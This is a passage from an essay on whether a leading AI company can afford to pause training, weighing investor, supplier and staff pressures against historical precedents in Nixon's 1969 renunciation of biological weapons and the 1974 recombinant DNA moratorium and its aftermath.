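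Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and he thinks it looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. The founders also have a lot of money at stake. Financial Express lists about 245 million shares for Amodei, worth around $20 billion at the listing price, although he and the other founders have pledged to give away most of their wealth.

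Nothing in this structure forces Anthropic's leaders to give in to outside investors. They can probably pause if they want to, at least until the company runs short of money or too many staff object.

### The staff who threatened to leave OpenAI

In 2023, OpenAI's board found that it could not use its legal power without staff support. As the board of a non-profit, it had a duty to OpenAI's mission, not to investors. On 17 November it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Microsoft had offered jobs to all the employees. Altman returned less than a week after his dismissal.

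Altman's dismissal had put in doubt a share sale from which many OpenAI employees stood to make a lot of money. Investors led by Thrive Capital were preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. The sale went ahead after Altman came back.

The board had not proposed a safety pause, so the employees who signed the letter were not voting against one. They were also angry that the directors had explained so little, and many were loyal to Altman or afraid that the company would collapse. Some may have signed because nearly all their colleagues had. Ilya Sutskever signed even though he had voted to dismiss Altman.

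One complaint in the letter bears directly on a pause. The signatories said the board had told OpenAI's executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". A board that puts safety first might have to accept the company's destruction in an extreme case, but the staff would not. If they had moved to Microsoft, they could have continued much of the same work, so destroying OpenAI might not have slowed AI development much.

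A chief executive whom the staff trust could pause more easily than OpenAI's board could have. Amodei also explained his reasons in November 2026, and Anthropic's staff had joined a company that advertised its concern for safety. A six-week delay would not necessarily lead 90 percent of them to threaten to leave. They might react differently to a year-long pause if rivals were offering them jobs on more advanced models.

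### Recruiting offers and pay in shares

Meta's recruiting in 2025 showed how much a company that is behind might pay for the leader's researchers. In June, Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied that only a small number of senior people were offered such terms. Several researchers moved from OpenAI to Meta that summer.

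Offers like these make a long pause riskier. A researcher who wants to train the best model in the world may not want to spend a year on security, and a follower who hires that researcher could use their knowledge to catch up. But the offers had limited benefit for Meta, which does not seem to have taken the lead from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic afterwards. Amodei said that many of his employees had turned Meta down, and that he would not match offers to individuals because it would be unfair to their colleagues. He had an interest in making Anthropic's staff sound loyal, but there is no sign that they left in large numbers.

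AI companies give employees much of their pay in shares, so staff have a financial interest in the company's growth. Anthropic shares worth $1 million at the listing price were worth about $890,000 at their low on 25 November and $1.28 million at the close on 30 November. If a long pause drove the price down, employees would lose money, and Anthropic would have to give them more shares to match a rival's offer.

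The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic also restricted share sales by most existing holders for up to 180 days, though employees who were not founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings from the first day. When Amodei announced the delay, much of employees' wealth still depended on what investors would think of the company months later.

Shares can also keep people from leaving during a short pause. Employees usually earn them over several years and lose any unearned shares if they resign. Some have pledged shares to charity, so a lower share price would mean less money for the causes they support.

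### Staff who want more caution

Other employees push their companies to be more careful. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he accused both companies of "racing headlong toward a self-improving superintelligence". NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested, so his protest probably cost him money. Wang and Soni report that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who remained at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill humans within a decade at more than 10 percent.

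Resignations can warn the public and embarrass a company, but they also remove people who would have argued for caution inside it. When Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in 2024, the company dissolved their team. The resignations that hurt OpenAI most were probably those of Anthropic's founders, who created one of its strongest rivals. A company has good reason to avoid losing staff this way, though these departures also added a competitor to the race.

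In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Two months later, Amodei gave his essay almost the same title. The letter may have influenced him or made it easier for him to call for slower progress, but he had worried about AI risks for years, and the attack on Hugging Face also happened in July. Signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, but it can still put pressure on executives, because they need the employees who signed to build their next model.

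If the November reports about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI are accurate, some of the argument about which models are too dangerous to release happens before the public knows they exist. Executives who expect staff to tell journalists about ignored warnings may be more careful, but they may also tell fewer employees about their most dangerous models.

Amodei believes caution helps Anthropic hire. He says the company has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of a responsible practice. He asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become "much more interested" in the practice. If he is right, a company that pauses could attract people who want to work somewhere careful, and its rivals might have to become more careful to compete for them.

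Mowshowitz likes this idea but worries that candidates might mention a responsible practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. A rival would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. Asking people who turned Anthropic down or left would be a better test, because they have less reason to please the company. Recruits may also want both safety and a place at the frontier, so Anthropic's success at hiring while near the front does not show that it could hire as well after falling behind.

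The staff changes that accompanied the training delay will provide some evidence of whether a pause would drive Anthropic's researchers away. If the senior technical leaders moving to safety work stay and do useful work, the company will have less reason to fear this. If many leave for companies that are still training larger models, a longer pause will look much harder.

### Documented and inferred pressures

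| Source of pressure | What the records show | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Anthropic told investors that new models drive revenue | How much revenue a delay loses, and how many customers would leave for good |
| Computing suppliers | Anthropic must pay most of what it has promised, whether or not it uses the computers | That these payments have ever shortened a pause |
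| Shareholders | They bought the shares after Anthropic had disclosed the delay, and they cannot outvote the founders | That they pressed for a shorter waiting period |
| Staff who gain from growth | Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave in 2023, with a share sale pending | That staff would leave because of a safety pause |
| Staff who want caution | Some resigned over safety, and others signed an open letter | That they caused a leader to slow down |

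Financial pressure is therefore strongest against long pauses. A leader with Anthropic's cash can survive a delay of six weeks, and probably one of three months, if its rivals do not take too many of its customers. Its directors do not appear to need outside shareholders' permission to pause. Money alone does not explain why leaders so rarely accept even short delays in training. They may care more about losing first place than about losing revenue, or they may not think the danger justifies stopping.

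## The United States renounces biological weapons, 1969

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme. The United States was probably well ahead of the Soviet Union in these weapons, but it gave up little military strength because it kept its nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union later signed a treaty banning biological weapons while secretly building a much larger programme. A government may find it easier to stop such work than an AI company would, because it has no shareholders to repay and is less likely to lose its scientists to a rival.

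### The programme and the review

By 1969, the United States had been producing biological agents at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas for about 15 years. In the 1950s it had worked on anthrax cluster bombs, each holding 536 small bombs, for possible attacks on Soviet cities. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg 2014) adds that American scientists bred germs to be deadlier and hardier, and tried to make some resistant to antibiotics.

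The government had never settled what these weapons were for. The *Analytical Summary Prepared by the National Security Council Staff*, written in October 1969 and published by the State Department, stated that there was "no comprehensive or coherent national policy" on chemical or biological weapons. The public was uneasy after nerve agent from an army test killed thousands of sheep in Utah in 1968, and many people at home and abroad objected to the American use of herbicides in Vietnam.

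The defense secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review, and Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, supported him. The White House ordered it on 28 May. According to the summaries in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, Laird's department was late with its contribution, so Kissinger extended the deadline to October. Laird also wanted officials to stop using the term "CBW" because it lumped chemical warfare together with biological research.

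On 30 October, senior officials sent the resulting report back for revision. They wanted it to treat biological weapons, chemical weapons, and tear gas and herbicides as separate questions, and to clarify the difference between offensive and defensive research, according to a record released by the Nixon Library (2019). This separation made it possible to give up biological weapons without giving up the others.

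Tucker (2002), in *A Farewell to Germs*, examines how the administration reached its decisions and some of their unintended consequences. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who lead the armed services, wanted to keep an offensive programme as a deterrent and as insurance against a Soviet surprise. The State Department, the government's arms control agency and the president's science advisers favoured ending it, as did Laird. The National Security Council spent most of its 18 November meeting on chemical weapons, tear gas and herbicides, which suggests that biological weapons had become the easier question.

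Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Kissinger, was an influential outside critic. While visiting the army's germ-weapons laboratory in 1963, he had asked an officer why the United States wanted such weapons, and the officer said they were much cheaper than nuclear ones. Meselson thought this was a reason for the United States not to develop them, because a cheap weapon of mass killing would be most useful to countries that couldn't afford anything else. In September 1969 he privately circulated a paper on the Geneva Protocol, a 1925 agreement against using chemical and biological weapons in war, which the United States had not ratified. The Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists his paper among the key documents.

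### What Nixon gave up and what he kept

Nixon's order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (State Department, 1969), renounced all biological warfare, including the use of germs meant to sicken people without killing them. It limited research to defence, such as vaccines and safety measures, but allowed scientists to study offensive uses where necessary to work out what to defend against. It also told Defence Secretary Melvin Laird to recommend how to dispose of existing stocks.

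Under the same order, the United States kept chemical weapons for retaliation and promised only not to use them first. That promise did not cover tear gas or herbicides, both of which American forces were using in Vietnam.

The announcement did not settle the policy on toxins, the poisons that living things make. Officials disagreed about whether to count them as chemical or biological weapons, because a toxin such as botulinum toxin comes from bacteria but cannot multiply or spread from person to person. In January 1970 Meselson circulated another paper, "What Policy for Toxins?", and in February Nixon renounced toxin weapons too, whether made by bacteria or in a chemical plant. The army destroyed its biological stocks in 1971 and 1972 and turned its facilities over to other work, including cancer research.

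### Why a nuclear power wanted to close the field

The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and germ weapons added little to that deterrent. They were also awkward to use, because diseases take days to develop and the wind can carry germs the wrong way. Few other countries could afford a nuclear arsenal, but many might be able to build a biological one. If American research made germ weapons cheaper or more acceptable, poorer countries would gain more from it than the United States would.

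This argument depends on how much the American programme affects other countries' decisions to build germ weapons. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the programme adds 1 unit to US security but makes five other countries each 10 percentage points more likely to build these weapons. If each of those arsenals would reduce US security by 5 units, the expected loss is 5 × 0.1 × 5 = 2.5 units, which is more than the programme adds. If the other countries would make the same choice whatever the United States did, the expected loss is zero and the programme is worth keeping.

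Some evidence suggests that American work did help others. Leitenberg reports that after 1945 the Soviet programme learned from two books by a leading American germ-weapons scientist, and apparently acquired technical reports that the US Department of Defense had published carelessly. AI leaders have the same problem when followers learn from their papers. If a leader stops its research, followers get no new ideas from it, but they can still use what is already out.

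Biological weapons are cheap, but that does not make them equivalent to nuclear weapons. An essay reposted on the website Transcend calls the "poor man's atomic bomb" a myth, because weapons that can kill as many people as nuclear weapons do not necessarily have the same political effect. If that is right, American officials may have had less to fear from poorer countries than they thought, and they also had less reason to keep biological weapons themselves.

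### Safety or advantage

Nixon said biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". He had a safety reason for giving them up, since an epidemic could reach the attacker's own people. But most of the agents in the American arsenal did not spread from person to person, so this reason applied better to biological weapons in general than to the ones he was destroying.

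*Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, finds it plausible that Nixon also wanted the decision to persuade other countries that germ weapons had little military use and were not worth the effort. The review calls this message misleading because secret American field trials had shown that the weapons could kill on a huge scale. But even a very deadly weapon can be of little use to a country that already has thousands of nuclear warheads, so the message was more misleading for countries that had none.

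Nixon could also expect credit for restraint while the war in Vietnam was damaging his country's reputation. State Department historians write that the announcement was meant to prepare the way for the Senate to approve the Geneva Protocol. The United States did not ratify it until 1975, after a long dispute over tear gas and herbicides.

Safety and advantage were both reasons for the United States to renounce biological weapons, so it is hard to tell how much each influenced Nixon's decision. But he kept the chemical weapons that the military still wanted for retaliation and the herbicides it was using, though both could do serious harm. This suggests that safety could persuade him to give up a weapon only when the military would lose little by it.

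### A treaty without inspections

Britain had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in August 1969, and Nixon's order supported the proposal's aims. The Soviet Union at first opposed separating biological from chemical weapons but dropped this objection in 1971. Countries began signing the resulting Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. It bans developing, producing and keeping germs or toxins for hostile purposes.

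Leitenberg notes that the United States and the Soviet Union removed two important parts of the British draft, the ban on research and the system of on-site inspections. The United States had already given up its biological weapons, so it could no longer trade them for inspections. It also had less to lose from a weak treaty than a country that relied on it for protection, because it still had its nuclear deterrent.

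At the end of 1971, a few months before the Biological Weapons Convention was signed, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme. According to Leitenberg, the programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities for research, development and production. At least seven or eight plants were ready to start making biological agents if war seemed likely, and together they could make thousands of tons within a year. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and ways of delivering them. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes it as by far the largest and most sophisticated biological weapons programme any nation has undertaken.

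The Soviet programme also endangered Soviet citizens. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a production plant in Sverdlovsk, and the wind carried it over part of the city and six villages. Western governments learned of the full programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, almost 18 years after its expansion began. American and British leaders and officials then pressed the Soviet government as many as 15 times to close it, without success. Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, but Vladimir Putin's government later went back to denying it.

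The threat to resume racing, which can sustain restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, is almost useless when cheating stays hidden for 18 years.

### Whether American restraint affected Soviet decisions

The order of events helps in judging the possible explanations.

| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| August 1967 | | Leaders review evidence of a large American programme and order preparations to match it |
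| November 1969 | Nixon renounces biological weapons | |
| 1970 or early 1971 | | A leading biochemist reportedly urges the party to use new biotechnology for weapons |
| Mid-1971 | Officials stop sending false stories about a secret American programme | |
| End of 1971 | | Leaders approve the expansion |
| April 1972 | Signs the Convention | Signs the Convention |
| August 1972 | Shows former weapons buildings to a Soviet delegation | |

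Historians know much more about the American side than the Soviet side. The National Security Archive (2001), a research group in Washington, published key American documents after that autumn's anthrax attacks. Soviet documents from the time of the decision are still secret, so accounts of it rely heavily on defectors and on scientists who were not present when it was made.

Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, finds that the Soviet programme was making so little progress in the late 1960s that the military considered closing it. The programme's supporters included Yuri Ovchinnikov, the biochemist in the table, who feared that Soviet biology was falling far behind the West after Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed modern genetics for decades. Ovchinnikov could get money to catch up by presenting genetic engineering as a source of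 new weapons. In a perhaps apocryphal quotation, he said that the party would not pay for ten drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Western scientists would soon pause some of their own genetic engineering work because of its dangers.

His ally in the military was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the programme. Some of Smirnov's colleagues already thought that nuclear weapons made germ weapons unnecessary, and Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision may have strengthened their case. Smirnov probably answered that the Americans had lied and had moved the work to universities and private companies. Soviet scientists later recalled hearing the same claim in security briefings.

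If Soviet leaders had believed Nixon, they would have had one less reason to expand their biological weapons programme. But he gave them little they could check before they decided. A delegation visited the former weapons buildings in 1972, about eight months after the leadership had approved the expansion, and the delegation's leader complained that the visit was superficial. Even a thorough tour could not have proved that no university was doing secret work. The American exemption for defensive research made checking harder still, because some experiments can serve both attack and defence.

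The United States also undermined its own message. From 1965, the FBI and the army fed the Soviet Union false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the offensive biological programme was continuing in secret. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the false messages stopped by the middle of that year.

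Historians have not settled how much harm the false stories did. In their 2012 history of the Soviet programme, Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote that the stories may have led to the huge expansion of Soviet anthrax work (quoted in Bangor Daily News, *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*, 2012). Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the Convention. He relied on interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists, and on party documents from 1986 to 1992 that contain no mention of the deception. Those documents are weak evidence because officials wrote them at least 15 years after the decision. The two statements are compatible if the stories increased anthrax production but did not cause the wider programme.

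Soviet leaders could also have seen the American withdrawal as an opportunity. Zilinskas believes they wanted weapons that their enemies did not know about and could not defend against, and a country that has closed its offensive programme may be easier to surprise. But he does not include the American withdrawal among the six factors he identifies behind the Soviet decision: the existing programme, a civilian industry that could hide a new one, ambitious scientists, a military eager for Western technology, plans for war with the United States or China, and a good chance of keeping it secret. Most of these would have existed even if Nixon had kept his weapons, and the Soviet fear of an American programme would then have been justified.

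American restraint most likely had little effect on the main Soviet decision, mainly because Soviet leaders did not believe it was real or because supporters of the new programme deliberately gave them reason to doubt it.

### The five tests

| Test | United States, 1969 to 1972 |
|---|---|
| Was it ahead? | Probably, although it knew little about the Soviet programme |
| Did it slow something it could have continued? | Yes. It ended offensive work and destroyed its stocks |
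| Did it give safety as the reason then? | Yes, along with other reasons |
| Did the time go into safety work? | Partly, into defensive research, but it was not trying to gain time |
| Did it give up time to followers? | Yes, its whole lead, though at little cost to its security |

The United States gave up a working capability altogether, which is more than any AI company has done so far. But this was closer to dropping out of a race than to spending a lead, since Nixon did not plan to resume development once the weapons were safer. He could let a rival overtake the United States in biological weapons because the country was still competing in nuclear ones.

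The case is therefore good evidence that a leader will abandon a dangerous capability when it has a substitute and loses little by giving it up, but poor evidence that a rival will follow, even if the rival signs an agreement to do so. Meselson still thinks the decision was worthwhile. He told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if the United States had kept developing germ weapons, it would have undermined any lasting rule against them and faced a much greater threat. His argument is plausible for countries that had not yet started developing them, though nobody can know how many would have built such weapons if Nixon had kept the American ones.

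An AI company could most easily follow Nixon's example by giving up a narrow capability that it hardly needs. For example, it could refuse to train a model to design viruses and still sell the same customers a model that writes software. Pausing its most capable general model is much harder, because that model keeps the company ahead and the company has no substitute for it.

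## The pause on recombinant DNA research and the Asilomar conference, 1974 to 1976

In July 1974, eleven American biologists asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The group included two inventors of the main technique. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied until scientists met at Asilomar, California, seven months later and agreed how the work could resume. The leading scientists kept their advantage because their competitors stopped too. The rules that followed came under much more pressure once there was money to be made from insulin.

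### A new way to combine DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA with enzymes that left matching ends, so a piece from a frog or a fruit fly would stick to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA found in bacteria. They put the plasmid into a bacterium, which copied the foreign DNA as it multiplied. They mostly used *E. coli*, a species that lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. An escaped bacterium might therefore spread genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or genes from a virus that causes cancer.

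In 1970 the Stanford biologist Paul Berg proposed that a student, Janet Mertz, join DNA from the monkey virus SV40 to a virus that infects bacteria, then put the result into bacteria. When Mertz described the plan at a course in 1971, Robert Pollack, one of the instructors, phoned Berg to talk him out of it. Berg dropped the experiment, according to Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a history prepared for a national bioethics commission.

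The worry returned in 1973, when Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) began splicing genes into bacteria. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger, and Berg chaired its committee.

### What stopped, and for how long

The committee published its appeal in the journal Science on 26 July 1974. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, treated experiments differently according to the danger they saw:

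| Experiment | What the committee asked |
|---|---|
| Giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already have | Do not start |
| Joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself | Do not start |
| Joining other animal DNA to plasmids or bacterial viruses | Weigh the plan carefully first |

In its letter, the committee proposed a much narrower pause than the halt to all recombinant DNA research that later accounts sometimes describe. It acknowledged that its concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". The committee asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to study the hazards and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. Scientists therefore knew from the start roughly when they would discuss resuming.

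The organizers of the February 1975 Asilomar conference invited about 150 people, 60 of them from outside the United States. The participants agreed that most experiments could go ahead if the precautions matched the danger. Riskier work would require more secure laboratories, as well as bacteria and plasmids unlikely to survive or spread outside them. The participants also agreed that a few experiments, such as those with genes from the most dangerous germs, should still wait.

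The voluntary halt had lasted seven months. On the day the conference ended, an NIH committee adopted the conference's draft conclusions as interim rules for federally funded research. NIH issued full guidelines sixteen months later, on 23 June 1976.

### Why laboratories complied

Cook-Deegan knows of no violations during the voluntary halt. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls it "universally observed", although many scientists protested. Johnson, who ran research at the drug company Eli Lilly, recalls in *Human insulin from recombinant DNA technology* (1983) that work stopped at the company too.

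Nobody inspected the laboratories, so this evidence is not conclusive. But a secret experiment would have been of little use to a biologist who wanted credit for it, because getting credit meant publishing, which would have revealed the breach. A short breach could still have escaped notice. When UCSF researchers broke the later NIH rules, the press did not report it for more than six months.

The small size of the field helped. Cohen and Boyer, who both signed the letter, had published their method only eight months earlier. Many laboratories also depended on NIH for money, which gave it power over them. In 1977, NIH held up Charles Thomas's grants for recombinant DNA work at Harvard for five months over missing paperwork. Thomas had called the dangers imaginary, but investigators found that he had followed the safety rules.

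No one had a product to lose by pausing, either. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) noted that the techniques had no practical application yet. An AI leader that paused would have to consider its customers, investors and suppliers.

Most importantly, scientists only had to accept a short, limited halt with a clear way to resume. Cook-Deegan compares this to asking racing drivers to "hold position for a few laps under the caution flag", which is much easier to accept than a permanent limit on their engines. Under that flag, all drivers slow down and nobody may overtake.

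### The race to make insulin

By 1977, there was money to be made from recombinant DNA. People with diabetes relied on insulin from pigs and cattle, and Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded, says it took 23,500 animals to make one pound. Bacteria carrying the insulin gene could replace the animals. Invention & Technology's *The New Insulin* reports that Walter Gilbert, who led a rival team at Harvard, was among the founders of another company, Biogen.

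The UCSF team broke the NIH rules while copying a rat's insulin gene, a step towards making human insulin. The team wanted to use pBR322, a new plasmid from Boyer's laboratory, to carry the gene into bacteria. In January 1977 the NIH committee approved pBR322 provisionally, but researchers could not use it until the NIH director certified it. Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the United States for six months, heard about the approval by phone and started work. Cook-Deegan accepts that Ullrich had misunderstood the rules.

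On 4 February, Ullrich and his colleagues learned that NIH had not certified the plasmid. They made no new copies of the gene but kept working with those they had, and by 2 March Ullrich had confirmed that he had the insulin gene. NIH had still certified neither of the plasmids the team had been waiting for. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March and repeated the work with the other plasmid, pMB9, after NIH certified it on 18 April. The team announced its success in May without mentioning the breach.

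The Harvard Crimson (1977) reported that autumn that other scientists were suspicious of how quickly the team had finished. In 1995 a judge in a patent case found that the published results had come from the forbidden plasmid. The judge relied partly on testimony from Gilbert, the team's old rival, but Ullrich himself thought it highly unlikely that one of the matching DNA sequences had turned up twice by chance. In 1997 an appeals court, the Federal Circuit, ruled that the choice of plasmid did not affect whether the work deserved a patent, but it still said that pBR322 "appears to have been used".

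The original judge also found that the team had kept using the results because of commercial interests. Howard Goodman, one of the laboratory's directors, contacted Eli Lilly on 9 March and met Genentech three days later. In his notes of a call to Genentech on 15 March, he wrote, "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet." His fellow director, William Rutter, later told the Senate that commercial interests had not spurred the experiments, but the judge concluded that Rutter had not been candid.

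This broke the rules, but it was not dangerous. Tests in May of that year showed that pBR322 was among the safest plasmids available, and Cook-Deegan considers pMB9, which the team used in order to comply, less safe. The NIH committee met only four times a year, while days mattered to the competing teams. A slow approval process can therefore both tempt people to break a rule and keep them from using a safer method.

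The Harvard team took more trouble to comply. The rules required much stricter containment for human genes than for rat genes, so Gilbert and his colleagues flew to England with the equipment for a whole laboratory and worked at Porton Down, a centre for research on germ warfare. Gilbert describes the trip in the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*. The Learning Center attributes the trip to a moratorium, but the voluntary halt had ended in 1975.

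Genentech and its partners at the City of Hope hospital made human insulin in bacteria in August 1978, using genes built from chemicals instead of taken from human cells. The guidelines applied to research with NIH support, so they did not bind a privately funded company, whatever DNA it used. This explains the success better than the common account that synthetic DNA fell outside the rules. Synthetic genes probably helped as well, because Genentech did not have to handle DNA from human cells, the work that had sent Gilbert to England. Many companies later submitted their plans to NIH voluntarily.

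However, lighter rules may not have decided the race. The National Academies' *Sources of Medical Technology* (1995) attributes Genentech's commercial success to goals and strategies that differed from those of the university teams, and doubts that they were all in a simple race for profit. The UCSF team also did not win the race, despite its breach. In November 1978 Gilbert told The Harvard Crimson (1978) that the San Francisco team still could not get its bacteria to read the insulin gene.

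Competition strained the rules, but they did not collapse. Cook-Deegan counts only two known violations: the one at UCSF and a doctor's unauthorised gene therapy on two patients in 1980.

### Criticisms of Asilomar

Johnson points out that most of the scientists at Asilomar were molecular biologists. He thinks the rules became looser once experts on infectious disease and containment had more say, although he worked for a company that stood to gain from looser rules. The organisers concentrated on laboratory accidents and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Meanwhile, Soviet scientists were secretly using the same biology to develop weapons.

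The conference's narrow agenda made quick agreement possible. Scientists might not have kept to the pause if the conference had tried to settle every question about genetics first. People were still raising the questions it left out in 1980, when leaders of the main American Protestant, Catholic and Jewish organisations wrote to President Carter that no government body was dealing adequately with the ethics of genetic engineering.

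Critics also object that scientists were regulating themselves. The people who wrote the rules for resuming the experiments wanted to do them, and the 16 reporters at the conference had to agree not to publish until it was over. Scientists then lobbied against stricter laws, and Congress never passed one. Cook-Deegan thinks that if the UCSF breach had become public in the spring of 1977, Congress might have acted, so researchers had a reason to keep it quiet.

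The usual defence is that only people in the field could have spotted the danger so early, and that NIH later added non-scientists to its committee. This is a good defence of the halt, since the scientists were restricting themselves, but it is less convincing for the rules that let them resume, because lenient rules served their own interests.

The dangers also turned out to be much smaller than many had feared. Biologists found that bacteria swap genes in nature, and NIH began loosening the guidelines substantially in 1978. But the committee had said in 1974 that it did not know how large the risk was, and it was reasonable to delay a few kinds of experiment by seven months to find out more. The detailed rules that followed were a greater burden, and Cook-Deegan concludes that putting inflexible restrictions into law would have been a serious mistake.

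### The appeal against mirror bacteria

On 12 December 2024, another group of scientists asked their colleagues not to create mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules of life exist in only one of two mirror-image forms. Proteins, for example, are made almost entirely of "left-handed" building blocks. A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed, so immune systems might fail to recognise it, viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and most antibiotics would probably not work against it. If it escaped, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

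Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* reports that 38 scientists made the appeal, with a 299-page technical report. Some had been leading the effort to build mirror life. According to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, they included recipients of a $3 million government grant awarded in 2019 to design and build mirror cells. The biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay were among the scientists who changed their minds. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* says enthusiasm faded once synthetic biologists discussed the idea with people in other fields, who had been scarce at Asilomar.

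The researchers gave up less than this might suggest. They estimated that mirror bacteria were at least ten years away. The useful products are individual mirror molecules, such as drugs that last longer in the body, and scientists can make those without making a living organism. Like Nixon when he gave up germ weapons, the researchers had a substitute for most of what they wanted.

The appeal has won support but has not produced a binding ban. Participants at a 2025 conference marking Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that a UNESCO committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. ECOticias reports that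 two American funders, the Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, have refused to pay for work aimed at creating mirror organisms. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wants more scientists and funders to make such promises, as a step towards government regulation.

The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, an October 2026 commentary by organisers of a conference in Singapore, says that in July the United States barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Many of these restrictions do not cover privately funded work, just as restrictions in the 1970s did not cover Genentech's. Scientists also disagree about how early to stop the research, because the same techniques lead to useful drugs and to mirror bacteria. They may have less time to decide, because researchers in Minnesota reported in 2026 that they had assembled a synthetic cell that could grow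 and divide for a few generations, though it was neither mirrored nor truly alive.

### The five tests

| Test | Recombinant DNA, July 1974 to February 1975 | Mirror bacteria, since December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Were they ahead? | Yes. They included inventors of the technique | Some were, though nobody was close to succeeding |
| Did they slow something they could have continued? | Yes, a few kinds of experiment | Yes, early work towards a distant goal |
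| Did they give safety as the reason then? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the time go into safety work? | Yes, mainly into agreeing on precautions | Partly, into studying the danger and possible limits |
| Did they give up time to followers? | Hardly any, because followers stopped too | No sign of it |

The 1974 halt passes the first four tests and falls short on the fifth only because it worked so well. Berg's committee could not make anyone else stop. Its members promised to postpone their own experiments before they knew whether their competitors would do the same, so they risked losing time, though they lost very little.
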